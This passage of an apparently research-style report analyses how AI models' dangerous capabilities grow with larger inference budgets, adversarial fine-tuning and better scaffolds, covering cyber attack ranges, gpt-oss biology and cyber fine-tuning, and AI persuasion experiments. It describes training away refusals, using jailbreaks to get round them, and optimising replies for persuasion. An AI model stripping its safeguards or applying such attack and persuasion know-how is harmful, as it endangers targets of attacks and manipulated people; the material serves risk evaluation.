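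AISI later expressed the gain in human working time. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon at 80% reliability grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the leading models, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. The second result is less reliable because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

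A likely reason for these gains is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that token use grew roughly in proportion to the time a human expert would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, in autonomous work as well as in cyber operations.

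### Cost per success

A low success rate is not very reassuring if another attempt costs only a few dollars. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (2025) therefore proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so each success cost $224. On another challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40 each, or $965 per success.

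These are averages, so an attacker could have to spend more. If runs are independent, spending $224 on the first challenge gives about a 64% chance of at least one success.

Testers can also use cost per success to decide how long a run should last. If the budget is too small, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. If it is too large, the tester keeps paying for agents that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose as they increased the budget. On Irregular's second challenge, successful runs cost about $7 on average, compared with $40 for all runs. If every success had come within the first $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

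Cost per success is most useful for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing when they fail, and is a poor guide to tasks that allow only one attempt. The figure also depends on prices and tools. Irregular points out that a success costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and that a skilled attacker with better tools might pay less than a tester.

### Attacks on whole networks

*Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and Irregular, uses two cyber ranges instead of short exercises that test one skill at a time. In "The Last Ones", the agent starts inside a simulated company network and must steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.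 The other range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial system.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in relative terms, about the same as going from 10 steps to 16.

In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the same 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. No model AISI tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

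Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than on the industrial equipment. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. That improvement came from changes Anthropic made to the model, so it is not an effect of budget or a post-release gain in this report's sense, even though the model kept its name.

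Differences between models can also be larger than any measured effect of budget. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the quickest run at about $50, though a setup error had given the model a head start.

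AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for that test, and no security team was trying to stop the models. The two earlier ranges also had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms on a real network.

### Seven benchmarks from different fields

These results show that budget matters in cyber operations, but not that it matters more there than elsewhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made the broadest comparison so far. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

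- TerminalBench: tasks on a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath: advanced mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions from many fields.
- HealthBench: difficult medical conversations, marked against criteria that doctors wrote.

All models ran in the same simple scaffold with context compaction, and each could submit many answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the largest budget other testers typically use with scores at a larger budget. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

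| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Under 0.1 |

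TerminalBench gained nearly as much per doubling of its budget as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks tiny because its budget rose by only about a third. AISI's summary of this research uses a different starting point, and so reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, that improvement had almost stopped by 16 million tokens.

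The figures are rough. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, and the gain on it varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. For the two software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate typical token budgets from other testers' limits on time or turns.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. They counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off, while newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models levelled off before 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model was flat within the typical budget.

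A curve can flatten because the model keeps submitting the same answer, even though it has tokens left. The researchers stopped a run if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and nearly all failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of failed runs used the whole budget even when the model received feedback on its answers.

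### Whether cyber stands out

For cyber operations, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag exercises and The Last Ones. On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, five times the largest budget on TerminalBench. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few steps and the newer version of Mythos Preview near the maximum score.

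Performance on cyber tasks therefore seems to keep improving up to larger budgets than performance on most other tasks, but it isn't clear that it improves more with each doubling. McFadyen and colleagues did not calculate a comparable gain for cyber because the data came from a separate protocol with a partly different set of models. AISI's result, a further 8% of tasks solved with a fivefold increase in budget, works out at about 3.4% per doubling, close to the figures for FrontierMath and TerminalBench. But AISI's figure counts tasks that no shorter run had solved, while the table gives average success rates.

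McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the domain may matter less than whether a task lets the model search, revise and check its work. On that view, cyber belongs in the same group as mathematics and command-line work.

None of these experiments tested hazardous biology or persuasion. HealthBench is the closest to biology, and its flat curve fits the prediction that biology gains little from a larger computing budget. This is weak evidence, however, because the models had no tools and McFadyen and colleagues list several possible causes for the flat curve, including missing knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold and the limits of the AI judge that marked the answers.

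Other results on autonomous work are mixed too. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress on work that would take an engineer weeks, which earlier models could not do. But METR saw little gain from a larger budget when it retested Claude Code.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a 2026 study of 500 software repairs, found that agents that used more tokens did not reliably do better. Human ratings of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that tokens grow with human working time. But the repairs were mostly short, while AISI compared tasks over a much wider range of lengths and counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each.

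*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on training other AI models, which is closer to the autonomous work that worries evaluators. When the trained model was tested on school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. Logarithmic gains would show a similar pattern, because going from half of a budget to all of it is only one doubling. The limit was more serious on harder tasks, where the agent spent its extra tokens refining its original strategy when it needed a different one.

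### Feedback and separate attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much agents benefit from feedback on whether their answers are correct. The scaffold marked each submitted answer as correct or incorrect in one condition, and only confirmed that the answer had been saved in the other.

Resubmitting answers helped on all five benchmarks, by an average of 6 to 17 points. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, the researchers found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success. This pattern partly supports the verifier argument. A model answering exam questions without tools has no other way to check its answers, whereas an agent on a command line can run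 its program and look at the result.

The scoring makes feedback look less important than it would be in practice. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. The scores without feedback therefore overstate how much a larger budget would help a user who can't recognise the best answer. In a small pilot, using a model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

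All the cyber data came from runs with feedback. That is reasonable for attacks whose success is obvious to the attacker, but it means the study can't show how much of the cyber gain depends on feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that together used the same computing budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference in points |
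|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 19 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 3 |

HealthBench questions have no single correct answer, so "success" on that benchmark means scoring above the median. Short runs helped only when each had enough tokens to make progress. On the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, short runs overtook the single long run only near the largest budget.

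Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, so testers can't assume that repeated short attempts will show a leading model's full ability. Wei and colleagues found that their small Qwen model gained much more from extra attempts than from extra turns, but the extra attempts also increased the total budget, so the two results don't contradict each other.

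McFadyen and colleagues call TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and the cyber tests "stateful" because the environment persists from one turn to the next, so a file the agent creates early in a run is still there later. Testers can still restart every one of these tasks from the same point, so the small benefit of short runs on stateful benchmarks is not evidence about real tasks that allow only one attempt, such as an attack on a live system.

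### Attack and defence

Raising the computing budget can have very different effects on different cyber security tasks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models on 39 hacking exercises from Cybench and 31 questions about two past attacks, one involving ransomware. To answer the questions, the agent had to search security logs, as an analyst would after a break-in.

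Most runs could cost up to $2.10 per task. Kassianik and colleagues then used the finished runs to calculate what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit to full run | Gain in points | Defence score, $0.80 limit to full run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0.0 |
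| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% to 77.8% | 4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra computation improves attack more than defence, but this held for only two of the four models. DeepSeek v4 Pro could not have gained on attack, because its spending limit on those runs was only $0.75. The results for Opus and GPT-5.5 partly reflect how much room they had to improve, since at $0.80 Opus already scored over 90% on defence and GPT-5.5 over 90% on attack.

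DeepSeek v4 Flash allows the fairest comparison, since it started at a similar level on attack and defence. It gained ten points on the former and none on the latter. When the researchers reran it on the defence questions with a limit of $4.20, twice the original, its score rose by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. This result has a flaw, because more of the longer runs hit a separate limit on the number of messages.

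The defence questions are also public and several years old. Even without logs or tools, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could earn about half the points, perhaps because they had seen the answers in training. That would leave fewer points for a larger budget to add.

Kassianik and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. In the hacking exercises, a larger budget allowed more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start. In the investigations, it often allowed more searches after the agent had already overlooked the crucial evidence. A larger budget therefore does not guarantee a large gain, even on cyber security tasks.

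### Missed ability or later gain

Most of the gains in these experiments are latent capability. The models' weights stayed the same, the scaffolds were simple, and a tester with $10 per run could have found much of the extra ability on release day. Someone who buys more tokens six months later may get results that the original test did not predict, mainly because that test stopped too early.

If a better method of compaction (summarising long runs) appears after a model's release, users will be able to make good use of larger computing budgets, and part of the resulting gain will come from the new method rather than the larger budget. Refusals can hide more ability than a small budget does. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on the hacking exercises because it refused most of them. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, it scored 87.2%. Other things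 may have changed between the two runs, but no budget increase in these experiments had nearly as large an effect.

Testers can't match every budget an attacker might have. Lecture slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, put the usual cost of a safety evaluation below $100 and point out that a determined state could easily spend $10 million. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic high-budget use.

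One option is to extrapolate the curve from cheaper runs, which AISI is trying to learn to do. This may work for one or two more doublings of the budget, but going from $100 to $10 million takes almost 17. At five percentage points per doubling, the trend would add more than 80 points and take many models past 100%. The curve must flatten before that, and researchers can't tell where from cheap runs.

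Tests with a fixed budget are also likely to miss more of what models can do with each new generation. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the cyber exercises and, to a lesser extent, on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. There was almost no such trend on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds no consistent change in the gain per token, but does find that the largest useful budget has grown over time.

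## Fine-tuning for biology and for cyber compared

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous others could make it by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyber operations.

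Biology scores rose substantially, while cyber scores barely changed. This fits the prediction that fine-tuning adds more in biology and counts against the broader hypothesis that cyber operations gain the most after release. But most of the biology gain came from web browsing and from removing refusals, and the training seems to have added little new skill in either domain.

### The assumed attacker and the training

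Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who still couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Even the low end of that budget, $1 million, is more than 25,000 times what Wei and colleagues spent on their small cyber agent, and about a tenth of the cost of training the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that training at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $9.5 million at the rental price in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

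The researchers worked with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights. They mainly trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for answering requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it expert questions from public and private collections. They also used o3, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, to insert errors into laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments), and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cyber operations, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with a command line, security tools and a web browser.

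OpenAI used four biology tests of its own:

- Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.
- Questions about faults in published protocols.
- Questions about faults in unpublished protocols, which the model could not have seen in training.
- Long-form questions about biological threats.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. The cyber tests were professional-level capture-the-flag exercises and five cyber ranges. A model passed an exercise if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

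The study did not cover persuasion, and it deliberately left out autonomous work. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's threshold for AI research. They also expected, plausibly but without testing it, that fine-tuning would add little because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks before release.

### The results side by side

| | Biology | Cyber operations |
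|---|---|---|
| Refusals before training | Many on the long-form questions, few on the other in-house tests | None |
| Effect of all the changes | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight rise on professional exercises, within the margin of error; zero on the ranges without hints |
| Effect of web browsing | One of the two main sources of improvement | Useful information 4% of the time |
| Comparison with o3 | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the other three in-house tests | Worse on the exercises; both at zero on the ranges without hints |

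OpenAI compared the copies with o3 because it had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On SecureBio's tests, the biology copy scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing. In the model card, which covers the released version rather than the near-final one, o3 also scores higher on tacit knowledge.

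The biology copy did better than human experts on some tests and worse on others. It easily beat the rough expert score of 20% on the long-form questions. On questions about faults in published protocols, it still scored below the median scientist's 42%, despite extra training on that skill.

In cyber operations, the fine-tuned copy scored three points below o3 on the professional exercises, according to the model card. The model card also reports that no model solved any of the cyber ranges, even with hints, but Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints.

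The zero scores on the ranges are weak evidence of whether the models improved, because an agent that gets twice as far through an attack still scores zero if it doesn't finish. The professional exercises are better evidence, because models solved some of them both before and after training.

### How much of the biology gain is new skill

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model that is 70% accurate but answers only 5% of such requests would score 3.5%. Removing its refusals would raise its score to 70% with no change in accuracy.

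Similarly, the original gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions because it refused to answer. The other three in-house tests drew few refusals, so they are better measures of ability.

The scores for each stage come from a machine-written summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the site Paper Notes, so they are best treated as approximate. The table gives them in percent, and each column adds one change to the column before it.

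| Test | Original model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Faults in published protocols | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

Averaged over the four tests, the score rose by about 21 points. Removing refusals contributed about 15 of these, browsing 4 and the biology training 2. This split depends heavily on the choice of tests, because all of the gain from removing refusals came from the long-form questions. Without those questions, the average gain is only 4 points. Browsing added about 4, the biology training added about 1, and removing refusals lowered the score by about 1.

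The same summary shows no clear benefit from training on OpenAI's biology data on the four tests from another organisation, SecureBio. When the model had a browser, the training changed its scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points.

Part of the gain from browsing also comes from the tool itself. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before release, so a user could probably get some of the improvement by connecting one, without any fine-tuning. Perplexity appears to have done something similar with its Deep Research product, adding browsing and perhaps some fine-tuning to DeepSeek R1. In the Paper Notes figures, Deep Research beat R1-0528 without browsing on all four SecureBio tests, by 1 to 16 points. Perplexity may have started from a different version of R1, so the browser may not account for all of the difference.

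The two domains look much more alike when refusals and browsing are excluded. Specialised training added perhaps a point or two in biology, and an amount too small to distinguish from chance in cyber operations. The headline results differ so much mainly because gpt-oss refused many of the long-form biology questions and none of the cyber tasks.

The biology gain can still be harmful, because someone who wants dangerous information benefits from a model that stops refusing, whether or not it has learned anything. But the model already had the ability, and a tester could have found much of it on release day. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, to measure what other open-weight models could do on the long-form questions.

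### Why the cyber training added little

One reason Wallace and colleagues give for the small cyber gain is that the two main sources of improvement in biology, removing refusals and adding browsing, could add little in cyber. The original model never refused a cyber test, and browsing was rarely useful. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. To keep the test fair, the researchers had to block websites with published solutions, which were the most helpful pages.

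The researchers' other reason is that most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, made formatting errors in tool calls, and dropped promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that a few hundred more hacking exercises made little difference.

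This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading failed attempts. The researchers did not fix these faults and measure how many more exercises the model then solved. Several of the faults also seem like ones a scaffold could fix. After Wei and colleagues' agent rewrote part of its own scaffold, unreadable replies no longer caused it to fail.

OpenAI tried a few other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points:

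- **Imitation.** The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss reword those attempts first, so that the training text would be closer to its own style. Neither version helped.
- **Choosing between actions.** At each step, the model proposed several commands and picked the one it considered best. This produced only minor gains.

They also estimated how far repeated attempts could go, using a modified version of the pass@k formula:

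pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added term, α, accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. From the fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues made what they call a naive estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

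The starting score already allowed 12 attempts, which helps explain why this study found so little gain in cyber operations. Wei and colleagues found that most of the benefit of retrying came within the first ten attempts, so OpenAI's test counted that benefit as part of the model's original ability.

The result also doesn't conflict much with Wei and colleagues' self-training experiment, in which training on 33 successful runs produced a gain in the plots but not in the failure counts. Their Qwen model had less training as an agent than OpenAI's model, and it practised on exercises of the same kind and difficulty as the test. OpenAI's model practised mostly on high-school and college exercises and was tested on professional ones, so it had to apply what it had learned to harder problems. A small gain on familiar exercises and almost none on harder ones could both be correct.

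The researchers tested whether extra computation at inference helps in biology by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer (majority voting). Scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve. This agrees with the prediction that biology gains little from extra computation, but the test is weak because majority voting lost most of the benefit of extra attempts in Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

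### What a better-equipped attacker might add

Wallace and colleagues meant to estimate the worst case, but they acknowledge that they may have fallen short of it. They used simple scaffolds, with no subagents to share the work and no specialised software for keeping track of a long attack. Better scaffolds could have made a difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that two weeks of work on the prompts, command-line tool and structure of AISI's cyber agent raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI tested a different model on different tasks, but its gain of nearly 10 points is larger than the gain from any method applied to gpt-oss in OpenAI's cyber tests.

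The training data were also limited. The cyber set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Collecting such examples takes experts, and a wealthy attacker might hire them.

METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, says its review did not cover actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. One example it gives is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. People with small budgets could then download the result, so many might eventually have access to capabilities that one attacker could not develop alone on the assumed budget.

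METR made 17 recommendations and considers five of the six most urgent implemented, including one to report refusals separately from lack of ability. METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how much more gpt-oss would have had to improve to be classified as High.

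It is also unclear whether restoring missing knowledge would have increased the biology gain. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. To see whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology, as they did on general benchmarks. The filtering apparently removed little that the tests measured, so restoring the material might not bring a quick gain. The researchers did not try this, but they list further training on the filtered documents as a possible way to improve the model's performance.

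The developers of specialised biology models such as Evo 2 left dangerous material out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. This is a gain in ability, because these models don't have refusals to remove as chatbots do. The study also found that some of the relevant information may already be present in the original model, so fine-tuning may partly bring out ability the model already had.

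The comparison with other open-weight models is also biased, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. The study therefore understates what those models could do if a malicious user fine-tuned them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added only a little to the existing risk. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

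### Tools for biological design

OpenAI's eight biology tests consisted of questions, while its cyber tests required the model to act as an agent. The comparison therefore mixes a difference between domains with a difference between types of test. A model that manages its time badly will fail a long hacking exercise but may still answer a question about a laboratory protocol. To see whether poor time management also limits models in biology, testers need to give them biological tasks with several steps.

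AISI has done this with the design of plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. Working entirely on a computer, the model has to find the right sequences, put them together and save the result in the correct format. AISI tested models released up to October 2025 and gave them web search and specialist software.

Tools made a large difference to the first part of the task. Models can now retrieve the sequences they need from online databases, even when the instructions don't name the sequences or say where to look. They still struggle to complete a design, for example because they join the pieces in the wrong order. So tools can supply missing facts, but they don't make a model reliable over a chain of steps, and gpt-oss had the same problem in cyber operations. AISI nevertheless thinks AI assistance might shorten this kind of work from weeks to days, mainly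 because agents can gather and combine information from several sources and use specialist software on their own.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a similar pattern in a comparison of AI agents with biologists who had doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. The best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that required creativity. The models could not automate the whole process.

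Even the retrieval step may have room to improve. Luebbert (2026), in *Paving the way for agents in biology*, argues that biological databases should be easier for agents to use. In the paper's case study, several research agents had to collect data from a public sequence database. At first even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy then rose to nearly 100%. If changes to databases can produce gains this large, a released model may become more useful in biology without any change to the model or its scaffold.

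These results concern what models can do with tools, and none measures how much a particular model gained after release. They do weaken one assumption behind the hypothesis, because computer-based biology can also involve long tasks. Better scaffolds might therefore help there for the same reasons as in cyber operations.

### Whether the pattern holds for stronger models

It is still uncertain whether the stronger open-weight models of 2026 would show the same difference between biology and cyber operations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release, though this recommendation is not evidence of what the tests would find. It argues that ordinary tests give only a lower bound, because a developer has to consider every version that other people might make.

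If Wallace and colleagues are right about what limited gpt-oss, fine-tuning for cyber could help newer models more. Open-weight models have become much better agents since 2025. DeepSeek v4 Flash, for instance, solved most of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking exercises. Once a model can manage its time and tools, the main obstacle may be missing specialist knowledge, which fine-tuning could add. But developers may already have trained these models so heavily on hacking exercises that more training would add little.

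Refusals could change the comparison even more. The biology copy of gpt-oss gained most from losing its refusals, while the cyber copy had not been refusing in the first place. Some newer models refuse cyber tasks, as the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol did in Kassianik and colleagues' experiment until OpenAI verified their account. If an open-weight model refused cyber requests as often, removing those refusals could produce a gain as large as the one on OpenAI's long-form biology questions, and fine-tuning could easily add more in cyber operations than in biology.

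## Experiments with human participants in persuasion and biology

OpenAI could test gpt-oss without recruiting participants because the tests consisted of questions and hacking exercises. Tests of persuasion and hands-on biology need participants, since the outcomes that matter are whether people change their opinions and whether they complete an experiment.

Testing with human participants is slow and imprecise. Opinions vary so much from person to person that a persuasion study can need tens of thousands of conversations to detect an average shift of half a point. In biology, a laboratory trial can last months.

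Comparing people with and without an AI model does not measure how much the model gained after release. The main persuasion experiments also compared different setups of the same model, but the biology trials below did not.

### The largest persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers used the before-and-after ratings described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 100, and included a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The text conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

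The published version keeps the preprint's main estimates and adds the starting effect for each. A two-point gain is proportionally larger for a model that moves opinions by 7 points than for one that moves them by 15, so the table gives both the gain and the starting effect.

| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain in points | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
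| Reward model chooses replies, leading closed models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 7.3 | 0.26 | Not significant |
| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Ten times more training computation | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |

For the supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained copies of two Llama 3.1 models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The copies learned to imitate those conversations but did not become significantly more persuasive.

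The reward model selects among the persuading model's replies and leaves that model's weights unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 earlier conversations for which they had measured how far each participant's opinion moved. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. For a participant worried about the cost of a policy, for example, the candidates might include different statistics or comparisons. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored each candidate in light of the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

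This is a form of what Epoch AI calls solution choice. A persuader can't try a reply on someone, see it fail and start again. The system partly gets around this by testing its replies against a prediction of the listener's reaction. That prediction is much less reliable than a captured flag in a hacking exercise, but it was good enough to help.

The reward model helped weak models most. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 without a reward model. For leading closed models, the reward model made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. They also think their method understates the possible gain, because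 the reward model chose only among replies written with the same prompt.

### The headline percentages

According to the study's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, attribute the 51% to targeted post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. The figure fits the small Llama model's rise from about 6 points to 9, so it is probably the largest gain on one weak model, and much more than a user could expect with a leading one.

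The 27% is the difference in effect between two prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while the information prompt told it to present many facts and pieces of evidence. The effect was 8.34 points with the basic prompt and 10.60 with the information prompt. Six other prompts used different strategies, and the best of them added 1.37 points. Two did worse than the basic prompt. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing.

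Personalisation had little effect. The researchers put the participant's views in the prompt, fine-tuned models on personalised conversations, and gave the reward model personal details such as age and political party, but none of these methods added more than one point.

If ten times more training computation adds 1.59 points, the information prompt's 2.26 points correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 26 times, with a range of 12 to 130 times given the uncertainty in the trend. The estimate is as large as many of Epoch AI's figures for mathematics and coding, so the unit exaggerates gains in persuasion here, much as it did in the earlier hypothetical example.

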